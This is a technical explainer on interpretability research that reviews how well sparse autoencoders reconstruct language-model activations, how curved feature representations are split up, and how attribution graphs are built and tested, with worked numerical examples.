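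The dominant latents were slightly harder to describe. Zhang and Wang applied their test with three texts, so guessing would give the right order one time in six. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs didn't show it. It was larger for some types, such as BatchTopK SAEs, where the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no such gap, which may reflect the less sparse settings used for them. The opposite result would be better, because the most active latents turn up most often in an explanation.

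Duplicates are a bigger concern. Two latents are near-duplicates if their decoder directions are very similar. In the median SAE, a latent from the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some of these pairs fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. Among all pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired largely at positions where the other also fired, which is compatible with absorption.

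A dictionary could meet the five criteria even if its latents are not the model's features. The criteria test whether the dictionary matches concepts that people want to explain, and a model may divide up its computation differently. Zhang and Wang accept that a dictionary could meet all five and still be unsuitable for causal claims, which also depend on how later layers use the latents.

The researchers checked later layers in one case of sharding, in an SAE with about 65,000 latents for Pythia-160M. One latent fires around "the" and was active at 316 positions. The other fires around possessives such as "whose" and was active at 57. They were active together at only 7 positions. The researchers added each latent's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither was naturally active. Both raised the logit of the same chosen token, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and their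 patterns of effects across prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.94. A circuit diagram would show these latents as two separate causes with different labels, although their directions have nearly the same effect on the model.

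## What sparse reconstructions leave out

The usual reconstruction scores are a poor measure of how much an SAE's error term matters to the model. Even the part an SAE does reconstruct can be hard to interpret, because some concepts seem to lie along curves rather than single directions.

### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The splice test measures how much the SAE's reconstruction error harms the model's predictions. Researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compare the model's loss before and after. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the loss rises by 0.1 nats, the probability of the correct token falls by about 10% on (geometric) average.

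Small differences in loss can separate models of very different ability, so Gao and his OpenAI colleagues expressed the increase in loss from using their SAE in terms of training compute. They found in 2024 that inserting an SAE with 16 million latents at a single layer of GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

More recent figures come from smaller, openly available models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at the middle layer of each model. The increase in loss from replacing the layer's activations with SAE reconstructions ranged from 0.08 nats for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B, with Llama-3.1-8B at 0.09. These dictionaries had only four latents per dimension and were trained on only 5 million tokens, so better ones should increase the loss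 less.

A larger dictionary can also look far worse. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced existing SAEs with 131,072 latents into Llama-3-8B. At layer 16, halfway through the model, the loss doubled from 5.3 to 10.7 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), and the spliced model's top prediction matched the original's only 18% of the time. The increase in loss was about 40 times what Delisle and Tan measured at the same depth in a closely related model.

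An SAE with eight times as many latents is unlikely to be 40 times worse, so much of the gap probably comes from how the SAEs were tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 largest latents for every SAE, even those that originally used a different rule. The two teams also used different texts and slightly different losses. Increases in loss from splicing in SAEs should therefore be compared across papers only after a close look at the procedures.

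The degradation also depends on the layer where the SAE is spliced in. In the same Llama experiments, it fell from 10.4 bits at layer 4 to 0.9 at layer 30. An error at an early layer passes through more of the model, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that later layers can greatly amplify it. The SAEs at later layers also reconstructed activations more accurately, so the shorter path through the model explains only part of the drop. In GPT-2 small, the layer made much less difference.

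Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raises the model's loss. This increase is averaged over all predictions, so it is insensitive to rare behaviours. Suppose an SAE destroys a behaviour that matters for one prediction in 10,000, and this raises the loss there by 5 nats. The average rises by 0.0005 nats, which nobody would notice in a total increase of 0.08 nats.

### Massive activations and the variance score

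The fraction of variance unexplained has a more serious limitation. In many transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP blocks write these massive activations, which cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens. The activations can be nearly the same whatever the text is about.

Because the values are so large, they dominate the variance. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer. Delisle and Tan call everything outside PC1 the content.

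The effect on the score follows from a short calculation. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. The error along PC1 is perpendicular to the error in the content, so their squared lengths add up:

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, since an error there would be very expensive in training. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

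If w₁ is 0.9 and the reported FVU is 0.05, the content FVU is 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. An SAE reported to explain 95% of the variance therefore fails to explain half of the variance in the content. Delisle and Tan checked the formula on nine models and found it accurate to within 0.2%. The table shows five of those models.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost (nats) |
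|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.004 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.008 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Of the five SAEs, the one for Qwen has the lowest reported fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) but misses the largest share of the content. The one for Gemma has the highest FVU but does the least damage when spliced into the model.

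Qwen's predictions depend on PC1, so an SAE can't safely drop it. When Delisle and Tan removed only the PC1 part of 141 latents' contributions, the loss rose by 6.1 nats. But reconstructing PC1 well is little evidence of how well an SAE reconstructs the rest of the activations.

This problem is much smaller in most of the published dictionaries the researchers checked. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the content FVU was typically 2–5% above the total FVU. For Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total. For Qwen Scope, it was 99 times the total, but this fell to about 1.03 times when the researchers left out the most extreme 0.8% of activations, roughly as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. Normalising activations or filtering out the extreme ones before measuring the error therefore removes most of the gap between the two measures.

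Massive activations also mislead researchers who look for important latents by ablating them. Suppose the PC1 part of an activation has length 100. One latent along PC1 can reconstruct it, but so can two latents at 60 degrees to PC1 on opposite sides, each active at 100, because their parts along PC1 add up to 100 and their perpendicular parts cancel. The TopK rule doesn't favor either solution, or any particular perpendicular direction. Ablating one latent of the pair leaves the other's perpendicular part, of length 87, uncanceled. The model's loss jumps and the ablated latent looks very important, though another training run might produce nothing like it.

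In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the first principal component (PC1) from the activation before passing it to the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, it also cut the content error by a third and the degradation from splicing the reconstruction into the model by 44%, but in the other models it reduced the content error by less than 5%.

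Agreement between whole dictionaries hardly changed, because only about 1% of latents are involved. But researchers often use ablation effects to decide which latents to include in a circuit, so that 1% can be central to an explanation. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked 32% of the time when they excluded PC1-aligned latents.

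### What the error contains

Even with PC1 excluded, the SAEs in this study missed 11–28% of the content. The most hopeful explanation is that the dictionaries were too small to include latents for the rarer features.

Widening the dictionary reduces the error, but slowly. When Delisle and Tan varied the width of their GPT-2 dictionary, the content FVU was 0.176 with 1,536 latents, 0.149 with 3,072 and 0.131 with 6,144. The second doubling removed 12% of the error. If each further doubling did the same, reducing the error to 1% would take about 20 more doublings and over 6 billion latents. This extrapolation is crude and probably underestimates large dictionaries a little, since the training data stayed at 5 million tokens. Doubling the number of active latents from 64 to 128 helped more, lowering the content FVU to 0.113, but it also makes every explanation longer.

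Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear transformation of the activation x can predict a large fraction of an SAE's error vector. At least two ordinary faults would have this effect. If an SAE returned 90% of every activation, the error would be exactly 0.1x. If it lacked a latent for some feature, the error would include that feature's contribution, which a linear map could roughly predict from x as long as other features interfered little. Rescaling the output would fix the first fault, and a wider dictionary would fix the second.

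The part of the error that no linear map predicts is harder to attribute to missing latents. Engels and his co-authors reduced it using SAEs trained on earlier components of the model, so some of it can be recovered from information elsewhere in the network. They also found that they could linearly predict the size of a large SAE's error on a given token from the errors of smaller SAEs, which means larger SAEs tend to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

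When researchers extrapolate the trend to larger SAEs, the error seems to level off above zero. One suggested reason is that part of the activation is dense, meaning that many small components are active at once. A method that describes each activation with a few dozen latents can't represent this dense part well at any dictionary size. If later layers use the dense part, a complete analysis would need another tool to describe it.

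### What a certificate of faithfulness guarantees

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal propose a mathematical test of whether a reconstruction preserves enough of the model's behaviour. They first run the SAE on a calibration text and list every latent that appears. Then they splice the SAE into the model, allow it to use only the listed latents, and measure three things on fresh text:

- the loss of the spliced model
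- the gap, which is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the spliced model
- the miss rate, which is the share of test sequences on which the SAE would have used a latent that is not on the list

Their theorem states that, at a confidence level the user picks,

true loss of the original model ≤ spliced loss + gap + Δ × miss rate + sampling margin

Here Δ is the largest difference in loss that any two models could have on a sequence. To keep it finite, the researchers mix the model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, Δ is about 17 bits. With the SAE at layer 30, the sum is 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029, or 7.17 bits. Adding the margin for 10,000 test sequences gives a bound of 7.92 bits. The researchers call any bound below 16.97 bits, the loss from uniform guessing, non-vacuous.

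The theorem assumes that the model, the SAE and the list of latents are all fixed before the test, and that the test sequences are independent samples from the distribution the claim covers. The bound may therefore not hold for unusual prompts. Its purpose is to show whether a bound computed through the SAE can still be useful. Measuring the model's loss directly, without an SAE, gives a much tighter estimate.

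That test is easy to pass. The spliced loss already includes the damage from the SAE, and the theorem then adds the gap, so the bound is roughly the original loss plus twice the damage. Llama's original loss is 5.3 bits. With plenty of test data and a complete list of latents, an SAE could do up to about 5.8 bits of damage and still get a non-vacuous certificate. That much damage lowers the probability of the correct token more than fiftyfold on average.

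Passing the test is less informative than failing it. At layer 20, Llama passed even a stricter version, although splicing in the SAE changed its top prediction 64% of the time. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 would fail with any amount of test data, which means that these SAEs, used in this way, severely degrade the model's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictive behaviour and say that the certificate does not cover what individual latents mean or cause.

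### Features that are curves

So far we have assumed that a feature is one direction, and that its strength is the distance along that direction. This makes sense for a property such as "is in French", but less sense for days of the week, which form a cycle.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). A readout along the Monday direction gives 0.62 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. The model needs two dimensions to represent the day, and the angle encodes which day it is. The vector's length has no obvious meaning, since being Tuesday isn't a matter of degree.

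In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama-3.1-8B for manifolds, which are curved structures with few dimensions inside a space with many. They wrote sentence templates in which only one concept varied, collected the activations at layer 19, and plotted them along their main directions. Days formed a cycle, as earlier work had found. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it, and ages, temperatures and years formed other smooth shapes. The researchers admit that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that these shapes meet the strict mathematical definition.

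A shape in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses, so the team also moved activations along the shapes. Moving from the average activation for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly. But this is weak evidence for a curve between neighbouring days, because at the midpoint the curve and the straight line differ by only 10% of the circle's radius.

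Longer moves separate the two better. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability company where much of this work took place, describes a small model trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's activations represented the car's position along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between distant positions, the image became garbled, and the car sometimes jumped to an unrelated place.

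The most detailed example in a large language model comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to add up the tokens' lengths as it goes. It represents the running total as a position on a curve, which attention heads then "twist" to estimate how much room is left on the line.

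A simplified example shows why rotation is useful. Suppose the current character count and the line width are points on the same circle, with one degree per character. If an attention head rotates the count forward by five degrees, the two points coincide, and their dot product peaks, exactly when five characters remain. Other heads with other rotations can detect other distances. Claude arranges the resulting estimates so that a linear rule can decide whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this account with interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the count.

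These cases show that some features are not single directions, but they don't show that this is true of most features. Researchers have mainly looked at concepts with an obvious order, such as dates, numbers and colours, which are the most likely to form curves.

### How an SAE covers a curve

An SAE can reconstruct a curve using only straight directions. It can do this in several ways, and the sparsity constraint tends to favour an unhelpful one.

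In the weekday example, four latents pointing right, left, up and down could reconstruct every day exactly. Tuesday would activate two of them, at 0.62 and 0.78. Seven latents, each pointing at one day, could also do this, and Tuesday would activate only its own latent, at 1. The second solution has a lower L1 penalty on Tuesday (λ rather than 1.40λ) and uses one TopK slot instead of two, so training favours it as long as the dictionary has room for the extra latents.

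A character count can take many more than seven values, so the number of latents limits how precisely they can represent it. With one latent active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents leave out up to 19% of the squared length at the points between them, while 36 leave out less than 1%. A wider dictionary can therefore score better by dividing the same curve into smaller pieces, without showing anything new about the model.

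Bhalla and colleagues call the solution with a small shared set of latents "compact capture" and the solution in which each latent covers its own stretch "shattering". In a mixture of the two, "dilution", many partly redundant latents cover overlapping stretches. On artificial data made from known shapes, such as circles, spheres and Möbius strips, TopK SAEs came closest to compact capture with about four active latents, and did worse with fewer or more. A real model presumably contains shapes with different numbers of dimensions, so no single setting would suit all of them.

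The team also proved that compact capture is possible under certain conditions, one of which is that no two latents point in similar directions. For a shape that spans a plane, such as the weekday circle, the cosine between any two latents must be below 1/3. The near-duplicates that Zhang and Wang counted in ordinary SAEs violate this limit.

In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the five types of SAE that Bhalla's team trained achieved compact capture on average. All of them needed many more latents than the shapes have dimensions, which is the pattern of dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on a particular final digit, and so on every tenth year, while others responded to the decade. According to Goodfire's May 2026 summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one temperature latent was labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and another, at the far end of the curve,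 was about extreme heat.

These labels are accurate, but the dictionary doesn't show that the latents belong to one scale or what order they come in. In less obvious cases, the labels don't reveal the concept at all. Goodfire found a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The 23 latents that reconstruct it have labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"', "The word 'correlation'" and "Human evolutionary history".

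This also affects interventions. Turning up a single latent pushes the activation off the curve, into a region that may never have come up in training, as with the garbled images of the car. This could be one reason steering with single latents often works poorly.

Splitting a representation into separate latents can also obscure a simple computation. Goodfire reports an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. If the weekdays are arranged on a circle, adding three days to any of them is the same rotation. With one latent per day, describing that rule takes seven separate facts, and describing the addition of any number of days from zero to six takes a table of 49 entries.

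Curves may also explain some of the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, because there are infinitely many equally good ways to cut a circle into seven pieces. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative results on SAEs come from reading latents one at a time, when only a group of them has a clear meaning.

### Putting the pieces back together

If that is right, researchers could keep their SAEs and sort the latents into groups afterwards. The obvious method, grouping latents with similar directions, doesn't work well because latents that belong in the same group can point in almost opposite directions, as those for Monday and Thursday do on the weekday circle.

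Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of firing instead. They describe each latent i as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to the combinations that occur:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than expected from their individual rates and the other latents, and negative if they fire together less often than that. Latents that jointly span a shape have positive couplings, while those that divide a shape between them, such as one for Monday and one for Tuesday, have negative couplings. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same group.

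On the artificial data, this procedure recovered every type of shape without information about which latents belonged together. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a structure the researchers hadn't been looking for that represents the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific writing.

This is good evidence that the dictionary retains the information, though the direct comparison of grouping methods was small, covering three known concepts with three latents each. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint firing separated the concepts cleanly, while the similarity of directions did not. The paper calls recovery after the fact "possible but unreliable", because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Goodfire says it is developing new architectures designed to find manifolds from the start.

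Regrouping also can't restore anything the SAE failed to reconstruct, because it works only with the latents. Comparing groups across seeds would be a useful check. If SAEs trained with different seeds divide the same curves in different ways, their groups should agree much better than their individual latents do.

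## How attribution graphs are built and what they omit

Ameisen and colleagues developed a method for building attribution graphs, which link the latents active on one prompt by their effects on each other and on the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

One of their cases is a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that Haiku considered rhymes in advance, although a model that produces one token at a time could write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the last word.

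### The local replacement model

The method starts from the replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoders stand in for the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model on prompts that the original model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On its own, the replacement model matched the original's top token only half the time. Errors compound because each layer of the transcoder reads a residual stream that earlier layers have distorted.

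To build a graph, the researchers therefore tie the replacement model to one prompt. They run the original model on it, record three things, and hold them constant:

- The error terms. At every layer and token position, they take the difference between the MLP block's output and the transcoder's copy, and add it back. Each of these differences becomes an error node in the graph.
- The attention patterns. Heads still move content between tokens, but always in the recorded proportions.
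- The normalisation factors. A transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each block reads it, and the researchers keep these divisors fixed.

The result is the local replacement model, whose activations and logits exactly equal the original model's on the prompt it was built for. They match because, at the first layer, the transcoder's output plus the error term is the MLP output by definition. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the logits.

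A transcoder that had learned nothing would pass the same test. If it always returned zero, the error terms would contain the whole MLP output and the logits would still be exactly right. Even a transcoder with small errors can match the model for the wrong reason. Suppose an MLP block computes x² and the transcoder computes 2x. At x = 3 the transcoder gives 6, and an error term of 3 brings the sum to the correct 9. If x rises to 4, the error term stays at 3, so the local replacement model gives 8 + 3 = 11, while the block gives 16. Ameisen and colleagues compare this with a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

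### Computing an edge

With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own activation threshold. The direct effect of a source latent s on the input of a target latent t is then a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is the sum over all linear paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. A path can stay in the residual stream or go through attention heads, but it can't go through another latent, because the graph shows that as two separate edges.

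The rhyme case can illustrate this with invented numbers and a two-dimensional residual stream. A latent for words that rhyme with "it" fires at strength 4 on the last word of the first line, and its decoder direction is (0.5, 1). At the line break, one attention head gives that word an attention weight of 0.6. The head's matrices double the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged, which turns the decoder direction into (1, 1). Multiplying by the attention weight gives (0.6, 0.6). The "rabbit" latent at the line break has the encoder direction (1, 0.5), and the dot product of these two vectors is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Multiplying by the first latent's strength gives an edge of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

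The edges into a latent add up to its total input, before the threshold. With more invented sources, the sum for the "rabbit" latent could look like this:

| Source | Edge |
|---|---|
| Latent for rhymes with "it" | +3.6 |
| Latent for "carrot" | +1.5 |
| Latent for legal text | −0.8 |
| Error nodes | +0.9 |
| Embedding of the line-break token | +0.2 |
| Total | 5.4 |

If the threshold is 1, the "rabbit" latent fires at 5.4. Without the rhyme latent, the total would be 1.8. Without the "carrot" latent as well, it would be 0.3, and the "rabbit" latent would switch off.

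Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't explain where their 0.9 comes from. The edge of 3.6 also depends on the head's attention weight of 0.6 on the rhyming word. The edge would have been zero without that attention, but the graph doesn't show why the head attended to the word.

### Pruning and grouping

With about a hundred active latents per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To rank them, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the table the absolute values sum to 7, so the rhyme latent supplies 3.6/7, or 51%, of the input to "rabbit". The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it. If A is the matrix of all these shares, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is

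B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. A node's influence is the total strength of its paths to the output. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that supply about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that supply about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. One side effect of using absolute values is that two sources contributing +5 and −5 both rank as important, although they cancel out.

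A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so people group similar latents into "supernodes" by hand. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. Automatic clustering could not produce all the groupings they needed.

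Grouping features is hard to avoid when dictionaries split them so finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. But grouping requires further judgement, and the researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams account for. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before looking at any intervention results, so that the results could not influence those choices.

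### The completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The graph completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. In the table, error nodes supply 0.9 of 7, so the inputs to "rabbit" are 87% complete. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the total path strength that comes from paths starting at the prompt's tokens, rather than at an error node, and ending at the output.

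Suppose the only route from prompt to output has three steps, and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Each dictionary has 10 million latents in total.

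| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The individual steps are about equally complete, so the large difference in replacement scores probably comes from the number of steps. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the published replacement scores.

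Shorter paths are not always more accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into latents at layer 1. The longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced each other over several layers. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer transcoder's graph omits part of the mechanism, despite its better score.

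Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. For a second acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that the default setting keeps, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. The researchers calculate these scores entirely within the local replacement model, so they cannot use them to detect a transcoder that produces the right output through a different mechanism from the model's.

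### Testing the rhyme graph on the original model

A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing latents in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The graph for the couplet ran from rhyme latents on "it" to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, and then to latents that promote the output "rabbit" just before the end of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyme and word latents at the line break, or injected others in their place, the probability of the final word changed substantially.

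Their most convincing test varied only where they intervened. They suppressed the latents for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. This affected the final word only when they intervened at the line break. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to have an effect at only that position.

Interventions can confirm the direction of an effect in the graph, but they provide little evidence about whether its exact size is right. Setting latents to zero often has too little effect, so researchers push them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is necessary because the latents capture only part of the mechanism. For each group of latents, the researchers also try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

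Part of the confirmation is also automatic, because the researchers keep attention patterns fixed during interventions. A change to the source therefore reaches the target through the same linear paths used to calculate the edge. The interventions really test the knock-on effects, such as whether suppressing the rhyme latents lowers "rabbit" at the line break and this in turn lowers the probability of "rabbit" as the last word. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each latent in the graph and compared its calculated influence on later latents with the actual change in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, but other tests of mechanistic faithfulness found much worse agreement many layers downstream.

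When Yang and colleagues extended the method to images in Gemma-3-4B, they intervened on the replacement model rather than on Gemma itself. Successful interventions of this kind are evidence that the graph describes the replacement model accurately, but they are only indirect evidence about Gemma.

Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model doesn't plan or the transcoder has no latents for the words it plans.

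### Whether smaller models plan rhymes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) generalizes the rhyme case into a test with two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later, which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if it also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely, since "is" would fit any capital. Reading a future word from the activations isn't enough to establish either condition. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has very predictable outputs but doesn't need to plan them. Hanna and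 Ameisen say the Haiku experiments met both conditions, because changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it.

They applied the test to five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a case that requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to write "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the next word, "accountant". In the graph for the 14B model, latents for "accountant" were already active at the word "is" and fed into latents that promote "an".

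| Model size | When "an" was correct | Latents for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 1.7B | Always wrote "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B, 8B | Sometimes wrote "an", more often at 8B | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14B | Wrote "an" over 80% of the time | Many active in both |

All five models did well when "a" was correct, but they could do so without planning, because "a" is much more common. The interventions fit this explanation. Removing the planned-word latents made the models worse at "an" and hardly affected "a". When a model had failed, multiplying these latents by five greatly improved its performance on "an", even in the 4B and 8B models. Doing the same to random latents didn't help.

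When Hanna and Ameisen froze all other latents, leaving only the "accountant" latent's direct effect on the logit of "an", the interventions worked much less well. The intermediate latents therefore matter, which counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" latent directly raises this logit because the two words often occur together. It is harder to rule out that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. But the same pattern appeared when models chose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog", where a stored phrase seems less likely.

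The results for couplets were weaker. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model found a proper rhyme for about 60%. Unlike Haiku's graphs, the graphs for its successes show little sign of the rhyme during most of the second line. Near the end, latents for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active, and attention heads attend to the end of the first line and carry the rhyming sound forward.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme latents at the end of a couplet's first line and injected the rhyme latents from another couplet. The larger models then ended the couplet with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is good evidence that these latents control the rhyme.

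To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original lines and from those written under this steering, then had the model complete both sets while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both. Steering had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. The exceptions were short phrases. In a few couplets, for instance, a latent for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

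Models that rhyme therefore do not all plan the way Haiku does. Size could explain the difference, since both kinds of planning improved from the smaller Qwen models to the larger ones, but so could training. The methods also differed. Hanna and Ameisen used separate transcoders for each layer, and their automatic rule for finding rhyme latents missed a fair number of them. A plan can go undetected when a latent is missed, so their negative result is less certain than their positive ones.

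### How attention chose where to look

The Qwen couplet circuit depends on attention heads attending to the first line at the right moment. The attribution graph takes this attention pattern as given, so Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to show that the "near the end of a line" latents cause it.

On some prompts, nearly everything of interest happens in this missing step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends on a second "Aunt". Models complete such texts with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current word. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the model more likely to output "Sally". Older methods could explain the induction mechanism, so the researchers admit that their graph could count as a regression.

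The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced Haiku's answer "B" back to latents for text that follows "(b)", but not to any that explained how the model identified 1945 as correct. A manual search found three latents that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they were crucial.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, set out to repair this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between latents and adding the result to the graphs. The basic idea follows from how attention works. A head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of a query vector, computed at the current token, and a key vector, computed at the earlier one. If latents describe the activations at both positions, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

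score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ Mᵢⱼ

qᵢ and kⱼ are the activations of latents at the current and the earlier token, and Mᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. Suppose a latent for "Aunt" fires at 2 on the current token, a latent for "the previous word was Aunt" fires at 3 on "Sally", and M is 0.5 for this pair. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for "Sally". The ordinary graph lacks this explanation of the score.

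The number of pairs limits this approach, since a hundred active latents at each position give 10,000 pairs for every head and every two tokens. Ameisen and colleagues had warned about this growth, and also that studying each head alone could be misleading because several heads may share one computation. The dictionary's errors also compound. If the latents capture 80% of the relevant signal at each of the two positions, the pairs capture only 64% of the score. The score for "Sally" alone doesn't determine how much attention "Sally" gets, because a head divides its attention among all earlier tokens according to their scores.

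*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) says that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes dividing the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

### Error nodes, silent latents and long prompts

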